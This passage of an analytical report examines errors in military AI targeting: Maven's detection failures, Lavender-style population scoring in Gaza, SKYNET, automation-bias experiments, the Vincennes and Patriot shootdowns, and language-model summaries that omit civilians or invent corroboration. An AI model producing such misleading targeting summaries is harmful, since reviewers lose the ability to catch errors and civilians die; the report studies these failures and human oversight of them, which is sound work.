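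Developers can correct this kind of failure, sometimes quickly, but they need new pictures from the new place and people who can label them correctly. In the first days of a war they may have neither. The Ukraine team was also sharing what it found with another army, which decided what to attack.

Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven, and that its accuracy can drop below 30 percent in deserts like western Iraq's, where weather can abruptly change the landscape. Other accounts say that the training data favoured deserts and that the system did worse elsewhere. Both could be right, because a model trained on one desert in clear weather may fail in another after a dust storm. Airwars does not say whether the 30 percent refers to precision or recall.

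When the Pentagon adapted Maven's algorithms to recognise Chinese warships from unmanned boats, even spray on the lens sometimes made the software lose track of a ship. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition on these boats had not succeeded, although in demonstrations the algorithms could sometimes pick out a Chinese destroyer.

Unlike bad weather, decoys are designed to cause errors. An inflatable launcher has the outline of a real one, so a detector that relies on outlines may give it a high score. Another sensor, such as a thermal camera that shows whether an engine is warm, can help. A strike on a decoy mostly wastes a weapon, unless people live nearby. Civilians are in more danger when an army hides real launchers under the canvas of ordinary lorries. Its enemy then has a reason to lower the score at which the detector flags a lorry, which would cause it to flag more civilian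 lorries.

### General models and pictures

Maven's detectors are specialised programs, separate from the large language model in the Maven Smart System. But current general-purpose models also accept images, so a hurried officer could ask one what a picture contains.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 such models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged about 86 percent when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

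The test overstates how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five earlier models had answered incorrectly. The gap between results on one try and on many tries is more relevant to targeting, because successive frames of a drone video are close variants of one picture. A system that is right about most frames can still be wrong about the one an officer looks at.

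Strengths also vary from model to model. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of 21 abilities but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max, a Chinese model, on colour. An armed force that switches to a better model therefore has to repeat its testing on its own task.

People make visual errors too, and on some tasks they now make more than AI models do. *FlowBench* (2026) asked people and models about the positions of objects in a scene. On questions that depended on a distance limit, such as how many objects were near another one, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 85.6 percent. The comparison is only indicative, because the two groups answered different sets of questions. People also did worse when movement had changed the correct answer. When it had changed which object was in front, every wrong answer people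 gave was the one that had been correct before the movement.

### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound in the Syrian village of Barisha where the Islamic State leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, was hiding. Most of the American surveillance was aimed at the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi identifies it as a van with three men inside. Helicopter fire killed two of them, the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and tore off the right hand of the third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat.

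Maven's role is the least certain part of this account. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, called the van "one of the vehicles" that had shown hostile intent, so Maven may have found a different vehicle. According to the military's report, troops saw the van approach an intersection at 11:26 p.m., which does not rule out an earlier software alert.

"We're farmers," Barakat told NPR (2019). He said he had no weapons and earned less than a dollar a day. By his account, the three had been working at an olive press and his friends were driving him home by the shortest route. The Zomia Center, a nonprofit that represents him, has receipts showing that he took olives to a press in the days before the strike.

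The US military rejected his claim. Its spokesman said in NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) that a helicopter fired warning shots, the van accelerated towards it, and the men ran towards the compound after the first hit. The military classed them as enemy combatants, although they had not opened fire and it had found no evidence of weapons. Dana Pittard, a retired general who had helped lead the war against Islamic State, thought the troops were justified in protecting themselves, but he also found it natural for a driver to accelerate after seeing a shot fired in the dark.

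NPR later sued for the military's confidential report and described it in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). The warning shots had landed about 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. Even at 15 miles per hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react. A pilot had taken a second explosion as a sign that the van carried weapons, but the investigators could not establish what had exploded. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex on the intelligence for calling the men combatants, but Central Command found no record that anyone had written one. The investigators did not speak to Barakat.

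In 2024, Central Command told NPR that a second review was nearly complete and would make a "final determination" of whether the men were civilians. Shabibi reports that the results were never released. The public evidence favours Barakat's account, since the only evidence the military has offered that the men were fighters is how they and the van moved.

If Maven did find this van, it correctly detected a vehicle. A test would count that as a true positive, which would raise the system's recall. If Barakat is right, the error came afterwards, when people mistook a van on a road for an enemy attack. Making the vehicle detector more accurate would not have prevented that error, and the three men might have gone unnoticed if the detector had missed the van.

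Correctly identifying an object as a launcher largely settles whether it is a lawful target, because launchers are military equipment, but correctly identifying a van does not help settle this. Suppose a city has 5,000 vans and fighters are using five of them. A perfect van detector would mark all 5,000, and if soldiers treated every marked van as a target, 99.9 percent of the targets would be civilian.

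Supporters of Maven argue that better detection would save civilians. Kraus quotes a team member who said that the ten Afghan civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021, in which Maven played no part, would have lived if the Pentagon had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Seven of the ten were children, and software that picked out small figures near the car might have stopped the strike. But the crews had followed the car for hours, could see it well enough, and were still wrong about the driver. Crews need information that is not in the picture, such as a name, an employer or phone records, to tell an aid worker from a bomber or a farm worker from a fighter.

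## Errors in scoring people as suspected fighters

Video could not show whether the men in the van at Barisha were farmers or fighters. An armed force that monitors a whole population can also check phone records, and it can use software to score everyone at once by how closely they resemble known fighters. The best-known example of such software is Lavender, which Israeli intelligence officers say they used in Gaza. The Israeli military denies that Lavender works this way.

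### From phone records to a score

The software starts with a list of people the military already believes are fighters. It holds the same kinds of facts, called features, about them and everyone else, such as whom they call, where their phones are at night and which chat groups they have joined. In training, an algorithm looks for combinations of features that are common among the people on the list and rare in the rest of the population. It then scores everyone on those combinations. Officers choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a possible target.

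Human Rights Watch (2024) identified a method called positive-unlabelled learning in a February 2023 presentation by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The officer described a tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The method gets its name from its training data, which contains known fighters (the positives) and many unclassified people (the unlabelled), but no confirmed civilians.

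Errors are hard to measure because the training data may not identify most of the fighters. Suppose a territory has a million adults, 30,000 of them fighters, and the military knows of 3,000. The other 27,000 are unlabelled, like the 970,000 civilians. An unlabelled man with a high score may be a fighter the military didn't know about or a civilian who resembles one. Nobody can tell which from the training data, so someone has to investigate him.

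The features used to rate people are also weak evidence. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, gives examples of what could raise a person's rating, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often. In a hypothetical population of 10,000 adults, 200 are fighters. If half the fighters and 5 percent of civilians change phones often, 100 of the 590 people who do so are fighters, or 17 percent. If war breaks out and the civilian share rises to 40 percent, fighters are 100 of 4,020, or 2.5 percent. Fighters are 2 percent of the whole population, so changing phones often is then almost useless as evidence.

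Something similar probably happened in Gaza. On 13 October 2023, Israel ordered everyone in the north, more than a million people, to leave within 24 hours. After that, a new address did not suggest that someone was a fighter. Retraining the software on wartime data could have reduced the weight it gave to features like a change of address, but Israel has not said whether it did this.

### Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?"

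Most of what the public knows about how Lavender was used comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, published jointly with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. It relies on the testimony of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had worked with AI targeting. The Guardian's report on the testimony relied on the same officers, as The Conversation points out, so it is not independent confirmation.

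The officers said Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. Four of them said it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. This figure is the number of people marked at the system's peak, not the number of strikes or deaths. A senior officer whom the report calls B. said the total "changed all the time" with the threshold.

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army allowed them to adopt Lavender's list without examining the intelligence behind each name. B. said the remaining review took 20 seconds per target, enough to check that the person was a man.

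The testimony is inconsistent about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. An officer called E. said it took place only in the first week or two. Another said the army began tracking everyone on Lavender's list only some weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. Any estimate of how many people died because of the list depends heavily on how long the bombing lasted, and nobody has published a reliable estimate.

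Unlike Lavender, which marks people, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) marks buildings. Its targets reportedly include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the military attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably uses the same learning method as Lavender, but it had less information about the Gospel. A family home is marked because a man who lives there has been labelled a militant, so if that label is wrong, the house is a false positive too.

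"Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of marked people and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. The name and the details come from the anonymous officers, but Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military has a tool with this function. One officer said he had once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

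### Labels and borrowed phones

A scoring program looks for people who resemble the suspected fighters in its training data, so if that data wrongly includes civilians, the program also flags people who resemble them. One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He did not consider the ministry's employees militants.

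A rescue worker in Gaza takes calls from strangers at all hours, drives towards explosions and speaks to the police every day. If the training data labels ten such people as fighters, the software will also give a high score to a rescue worker who has never met a militant.

Testing may not reveal that the system has mistaken a rescue worker for a Hamas operative. If the analysts who check the results also count rescue workers as operatives, they will record the answer as correct. B. said that when the army broadened its definition of an operative during the war, the machine began to flag "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy, says that names, nicknames and communication patterns are far from definitive evidence, and that broad or ambiguous categories make errors systematic.

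A member of Hamas's military wing is a lawful target, but a clerk in a Hamas-run ministry normally is not, so closeness to Hamas alone does not make someone a lawful target. Human Rights Watch objects that scoring a whole population reverses the legal presumption of civilian status. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, concludes that Lavender violates humanitarian law. That conclusion is strongest if officers struck on the basis of the score alone, since a score that only prompts an analyst to open a file is much easier to defend.

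Because the software follows a phone, it can lead to the wrong person even when the phone's original user was labelled correctly. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", whom the air force then bombed at home with his family. Other mistakes involved people who shared a militant's name and nickname.

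Locating the phone adds more errors. Human Rights Watch warns that neither a position estimated from cell towers nor a phone's GPS data is accurate enough on its own for a precise strike. The location also goes out of date quickly. One officer described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. By the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were inside. Three of the officers said they had witnessed a strike on a house that the intended target had already left.

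These errors compound. If the label is right nine times in ten, the phone is still with its owner nine times in ten, and the owner is still at home nine times in ten, about 73 percent of strikes reach a fighter (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), assuming the errors are unrelated.

### The 90 percent figure

Lavender's reported error rate of 10 percent comes from a single check. The officers said that around two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually reviewed a random sample of several hundred people whom the system had marked, and found that it had marked 90 percent of them correctly. This check measured precision. Nobody has reported Lavender's recall, which is the share of all fighters that it marks.

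The sample of 300 names was large enough for a rough estimate, putting the true accuracy rate between about 87 and 93 percent if chance were the only source of error. A bigger problem is that the standard for a correct answer is unclear. +972 Magazine describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere treats the 10 percent counted as errors as people outside Hamas's military wing. If the reviewers tested only for affiliation, they would have counted a Hamas policeman as correct, and Israel could lawfully have attacked fewer than 90 percent of the people on the list.

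The figure also applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". A hypothetical list the same size as Lavender's shows the effect that lowering the threshold can have.

| Part of the list | Names | Share correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 10,000 | 95% | 500 |
| Added by lowering the threshold | 27,000 | 80% | 5,400 |
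| Whole list | 37,000 | 84% | 5,900 |

The average of 84 percent applies to neither group. Lowering the threshold accounts for 5,400 of the 5,900 errors. Someone who approves a name from the second group has a one in five chance of being wrong, four times the chance in the first. On a day when the best-supported targets have run out, every target struck comes from the second group. A commander deciding how far to lower the threshold needs the error rate for the next names to be added, which can't be determined from the average.

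Some of the officers defended the system. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument is reasonable, because grief and anger distort judgment, and no published figure shows how often Israeli analysts were wrong when they investigated people by hand. But in earlier wars, they used that slower process for a few dozen senior commanders. With a one in ten error rate, five people on a list of 50 would be wrongly marked, compared with 3,700 on a list of 37,000. Since the army often struck marked men at home, their families were at risk as well.

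### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject most of this account. In an April 2024 statement, published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), they deny using any AI system that identifies terrorists or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". They describe Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack. In a longer explanation, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) add that an entry in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for identifying a target. They say an analyst must examine the intelligence, an authorised officer must approve the target, and a commander decides on the strike. They describe the Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for analysts to research.

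The military's denial that it uses prediction is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science centre. He described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that it had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. Whether or not this software was Lavender, it predicted who was a militant. The military could mean that it had stopped using the tool by 2024, but it has not said so.

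The IDF's and the officers' accounts of how much checking took place could both be partly true, since the IDF describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. But the officers also said the army approved the shortcut, which directly contradicts the IDF. Records of which files analysts opened before each strike would show who is right, but Israel has released none. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the evidence points to more concern with speed than with accuracy, but that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

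Abraham told GIJN's *+972 and Local Call* that some of his anonymous sources are whistleblowers and others speak openly because they think everything done in the war was justified. The second group has little reason to invent details that make the army look careless.

More officers have since spoken. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, introduced their documentary about the bombing of Gaza, whose title is the army's abbreviation for collateral damage. According to a website about the film, NAZA Documentary, 24 of the witnesses are intelligence officers. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, disputes that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. Because the film comes from the same journalist as the earlier testimony, an independent investigation with access to the army's records would add more than the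 film does.

### Signature strikes and SKYNET

People made similar errors before they had such software. From 2008, the CIA carried out "signature strikes" in Pakistan, which were drone attacks on unidentified people whose behaviour fitted a pattern, such as armed men gathering at a compound linked to al-Qaeda. In 2012 The New York Times reported that some State Department officials found the criteria too lax and joked that the CIA mistook three men doing jumping jacks for a training camp. Men loading fertiliser onto a lorry could be either bomb-makers or farmers.

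Even long surveillance may miss civilians. In January 2015, the United States struck an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan border that it had watched for hundreds of hours and believed held no civilians. The attack killed two hostages, the American aid worker Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. Their captors had kept them out of sight, so they were not part of any pattern of behaviour the drones could see.

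Around the same time, the US National Security Agency (NSA) was experimenting with scoring people. In 2015, The Intercept published slides about a program called SKYNET, leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. SKYNET searched the phone records of about 55 million people in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers, using features such as travel patterns and frequent changes of SIM card. The NSA had only seven known couriers to learn from. It trained the program on six and tested whether it could find the seventh among a random sample of other phone users.

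The slides give false-alarm rates of 0.18 percent for one version and 0.008 percent for a better one, both at a setting that misses half of the couriers. At those rates, the two versions would wrongly mark 99,000 and 4,400 people in a population of 55 million. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, a number chosen only for illustration, the better version would find 500 of them, and about nine in ten of the people it marked would not be couriers. Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, received one of the highest scores. He travelled to meet militants for interviews, and he denied belonging to al-Qaeda.

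The SKYNET slides describe a search for leads, and no public document connects a SKYNET score to a particular strike. Some headlines in 2016 suggested that SKYNET might have killed thousands of innocent people, but the slides do not show this. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimated that American drone strikes in Pakistan killed roughly 2,500 to 4,000 people in total, so the United States cannot have attacked everyone whom the weaker version would have marked. The slides are better evidence of how a journalist's work can look like a courier's.

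### Why errors seldom become corrections

Errors in scoring people as fighters are harder to discover when the person is killed, because he can't report that he was a civilian. When a bank's software wrongly blocks a payment, the customer complains, and the bank can use the complaint to improve the software. In November 2023, Israeli soldiers detained the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha on his way to Egypt because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a list of wanted people, according to Israel Hayom (2024), which relays reporting by The New York Times. He was alive to be questioned, and the mistake was discovered.

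In earlier wars in Gaza, Israeli intelligence checked after a strike whether the target was dead and who had died alongside him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. The anonymous officers told +972 Magazine that the army dropped this check for junior targets marked by AI. The air force reported whether the building had blown up, but the officers often did not know whether the marked man had died, so they could not learn if he was a civilian.

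+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that in May 2025 an internal army database listed about 8,900 militants as killed, 7,330 of them with certainty and 1,570 as "probably dead". A source said that specific intelligence supported each of the certain cases. Middle East Eye compares the 8,900 with the roughly 53,000 deaths that Gaza's health ministry had recorded by then, or 17 percent of the total. The real share of fighters may be higher, because the database cannot include those whom Israel never identified by name.

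Such a database does little to correct a scoring system. If the army wrongly lists a man as an operative and he dies, an accurate record of his death will still count him as an operative killed. If someone later uses the list of dead operatives as training data, the software will be trained to flag people like him. No public evidence shows that Israel has trained Lavender this way.

Officials can also have a motive for labelling people as fighters after their deaths. +972 Magazine's *‘Legitimization Cell’*, citing three anonymous intelligence sources, describes an Israeli unit that searched for material linking Gaza's journalists to Hamas in order to improve Israel's image abroad. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza* (Ben Daniel, 2026), a critical commentary, reports that the army's deputy chief of staff called all of the roughly 70,000 dead "terrorists". The army's own database does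 not support that claim. The New York Times reported in 2012 that officials in the American drone campaign counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence proved otherwise after his death, so civilian men whose deaths nobody investigated were counted as combatants killed.

The people who maintain the software may never learn of a mistake, even an admitted one. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and found that so far they have not included any investigation of the technology used to select the target.

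An armed force could measure these errors before approving any strikes by drawing 200 names at random from each band of scores and having analysts investigate them without seeing the scores. On the invented list of 37,000, samples of that size would be enough to distinguish the 95 percent group from the 80 percent group. The Israeli officers described one such sample, drawn from across the list about two weeks into the war, but did not describe another after the threshold changed.

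## Human review of machine recommendations

When software marks the wrong person or building, the officer who reviews the recommendation can still stop the strike. The protection this gives depends on the share of errors the officer catches. Suppose 10 percent of a system's recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors wrongly approves 2 percent of the list (0.1 × 0.2), and one who catches 20 percent wrongly approves 8 percent. On a list as long as Lavender's 37,000 names, the first reviewer would wrongly approve 740 people and the second 2,960.

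A detector might mark a lorry full of drainpipes as a rocket launcher. To catch the error, the reviewing officer needs time to look at the video. The officer also needs evidence from another source, such as a thermal camera, because the frame that the detector misclassified may mislead a person too. Knowing that the detector often mistakes pipes for launch tubes helps, since the officer otherwise has no reason to look harder at this lorry than at fifty others. Finally, the officer needs the authority to reject the recommendation without proving that the lorry is civilian.

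### Review times in Gaza and Iran

The best-known figure for review time is the 20 seconds per name that an anonymous Israeli officer, B., gave for people marked by Lavender. That is not enough time to find out who is carrying a marked man's phone. At that rate, 37,000 names take about 206 hours, so ten officers could finish in two long days. At half an hour per name, they would need about five months of 12-hour shifts.

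*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, treats these approvals as a documented case of a person being present without really overseeing anything. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, disagree. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they write that early reports of decisions made in seconds were "likely incorrect" and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

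The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Commanders who accept a known error rate may also decide that a very short review is enough. The short review would then be a policy, and a reviewer who followed it would be obeying orders rather than showing a personal bias towards machines. However, the 20-second figure comes from anonymous testimony about one category of target, so it does not establish the average review time across Israeli targeting.

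No reliable source gives a review time for the Iran campaign. The roughly 1,000 targets of the first day average one every 86 seconds, but this interval doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target. If 50 officers had each worked a 12-hour shift that day, they would have had 36 minutes per target. Staff had also prepared some of the targets years earlier. Records of which files reviewers opened, and for how long, would show how long reviews took, but the Pentagon has not published any. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough for control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

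### Experiments on following bad advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people defer to a machine when the stakes are high. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight pictures of places, each for about two-thirds of a second, with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer. They then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot introduced itself as fallible, and the researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children but did not tell them that the robot's advice was random.

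In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their answer 58 percent of the time when the robot disagreed. Their initial answers were right 72 percent of the time, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 54 percent of the time. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, participants reversed their answer in 67 percent of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent. A plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box was almost as persuasive as a talking humanoid. Participants were less likely to reverse their answer when they had first answered "civilian".

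Deferring to a second opinion makes sense if the adviser is good, and these participants were unsure of their own memory. But when a person is usually right, a random adviser contradicts more right answers than wrong ones, so following it makes the person less accurate. The participants could not discover this because they never learned which answers were correct. Israeli officers who did not find out whether a marked man had died were in a similar position.

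Holbrook and colleagues caution that their task does not resemble real military procedures. They suggest making people deliberate before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. Having people answer first is not enough, since the study's participants had done so.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is the largest study, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, randomly right or wrong, that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 percent for people with moderate knowledge and experience and fell to 16 percent for those with the most.

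Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. Their study compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone, so it does not show that a short training course would have this effect. It also counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the percentages measure reliance on AI rather than error.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong about the easier pictures, cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and the comparison group about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences such as age and sex. The paper's headline figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, are lower because they are shares of all trials with AI advice,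 including those where the advice was right.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 44 or 45 percent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust. The 516 trials counted for the cadets match the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include cadets who kept a correct answer the AI had confirmed.

The cadets' result is encouraging, but it does not show that their training made the difference, and cadets are not targeting officers. The experiment also tested only whether people accept a wrong recommendation, so it could not test whether they fail to act because no alert appears. That failure is closer to what happened before the Minab strike, when some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

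Advisers still influence people who are familiar with them. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre, then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The share was almost the same for robot and human advisers, and 28 of the 30 changed again when the adviser recommended the opposite. The question had no correct answer, so the study did not measure mistakes and is more relevant to judgments of proportionality.

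*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people kept making a biased program's errors after they stopped using it. An analyst who has worked with a faulty system for months may therefore repeat its mistakes in a manual check.

None of these experiments measures what share of errors a real targeting staff would catch. Real reviewers have colleagues, lawyers and usually more than ten seconds to decide. They may also be tired, and they may be less watchful because their system is probably wrong much less often than the advisers in the experiments. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a system's error rate falls from 10 to 5 percent but the reviewer then catches 40 percent of errors instead of 80, the share of recommendations that are wrong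 and still approved rises from 2 to 3 percent. An armed force could measure its own catch rate by planting known errors in exercises and counting how many its reviewers stop.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, made up of radar, computers and displays, recorded its data on tape. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the recorded data with what the crew reported.

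The Vincennes was in a gun battle with small Iranian boats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. One operator labelled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy". Another used a separate device to read its transponder, the radio that identifies an aircraft, and picked up a military code that the crew associated with F-14s. The signal probably came from a different aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had not adjusted the device's range setting as the airliner moved. This second operator announced a possible F-14, and most of the team accepted it.

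One officer saw the contact climbing, jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. The ship radioed repeated warnings but got no answer. When the aircraft was less than 15 miles away, an operator began reporting, and eventually shouting, that it was descending.

| | Aegis data | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Civilian code | Military code linked to F-14s |
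| Altitude at firing | About 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Course | Within the civilian air corridor | Turning to attack |

Rogers relied on an anti-air officer, who passed on reports that the aircraft was descending. The officer's console would have shown it climbing, but the officer trusted the operators and did not look. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

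A Navy medical team suggested that the operator had been affected by stress and "scenario fulfillment," in which someone convinced that an attack is coming may misread data that contradict it. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) puts more weight on the design of Aegis. Its large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to compare successive numbers to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this directly. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen a descending aircraft.

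The crew ignored correct data about altitude and speed, but they did not overrule a correct identification by Aegis. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The mistaken F-14 label also began with a reading from a machine. Kahn and colleagues therefore oversimplify the case when they write that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer.

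The inquiry found no culpable conduct by any American. It concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. It also held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly near a battle. The head of Central Command had given the anti-air officer a non-punitive letter of censure, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered its withdrawal. Carlucci promised psychological testing for operators and changes to the Aegis displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

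The inquiry corrected the first official account. Crowe had told the public that the plane was diving and outside its corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. But Ding counts more than 70 references to Rogers in the inquiry's 153-page report and none to RCA, which built the system.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system trusted the system when it was wrong. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as an incoming missile, killing both crew members. About ten days later, another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

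The crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide, and real targets were extremely rare. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. If the system mistook only one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms, compared with nine real attacks.

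The Patriot had already had trouble telling friend from foe in training, and Ding writes that operators and pilots knew about it. Knowing this was little help to a crew with a minute to act and no independent way to check the classification. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, wrote that with an inadequately trained crew the Patriot becomes "a de facto fully automated system", Breaking Defense reports. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army introduced measures to put people firmly in control, but a Patriot still shot down the F/A-18. Nearby Patriot radars tracking the same plane had produced a false missile track.

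More trust in the instruments might have saved the airliner shot down in 1988, but it would have made the Patriot crews more dangerous, so crews need to know which outputs are reliable in which conditions. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a Georgetown University research centre, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and finds that doctrine, training and procedure can all introduce automation bias. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that a system's design largely sets the conditions for meaningful oversight before anyone fields it.

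### Summaries by language models

A Patriot operator had to judge a symbol on a screen, whereas a language model can give the reviewer a fluent paragraph explaining why a building is a target, with coordinates and a priority. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, warn that operators may defer too much to such recommendations.

Omissions are especially hard to catch. Suppose a folder holds 40 reports on a warehouse. Thirty-nine describe military lorries arriving at night, and one mentions that families began sheltering in the basement last week. A summary of how the enemy uses the warehouse could leave out the families and still be accurate in every sentence. The reviewer would have to read all 40 reports to notice, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. Ranking can have the same effect if the model puts the report on the families 35th and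 the reviewer stops after ten.

Reviewers can miss invented details because they look like real ones. A model might write that two independent sources confirm a missile store when both reports repeat the same intercepted call. Asking the model to check its own summary is weak protection, since it may repeat the mistake. A reviewer is more likely to catch the error if every sentence in the summary links to the original report and the rules require someone to open it.

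These failures are possible, but none is documented as the cause of a particular strike, and their frequency in targeting is unknown. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those models were released in 2024 or earlier and answered from memory, so the results are a poor guide to how often a current model errs when it summarises documents. The Pentagon's AI strategy requires adoption of new frontier models within 30 days of release, which makes review harder because reviewers may be using a new model by the time they have learned how the old one fails.

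### Software as a second check

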